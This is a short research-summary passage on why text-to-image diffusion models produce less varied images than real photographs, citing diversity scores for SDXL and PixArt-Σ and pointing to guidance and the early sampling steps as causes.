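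*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that text-to-image models produce widely varied images from short prompts, and it treats long, detailed prompts as a problem for diversity. Some narrowing is correct because fewer images fit a detailed prompt, so a fair test has to compare generated images with real ones. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) makes that comparison on captioned photographs. On a measure of diversity given the caption, 20,000 real photographs scored 40.5, while the same number of images from the image models SDXL and PixArt-Σ scored 30.3 and 25.3, respectively.

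Something other than overfitting may cause that gap. Guidance makes samples match the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) attributes the low variety to the first sampling steps, where the image is almost pure noise and the best prediction is the average of all images that fit the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3, the part of the network's internal signal that encodes these global averages was nearly the same across 100 random starts, which may commit the samples to similar images before any detail forms.
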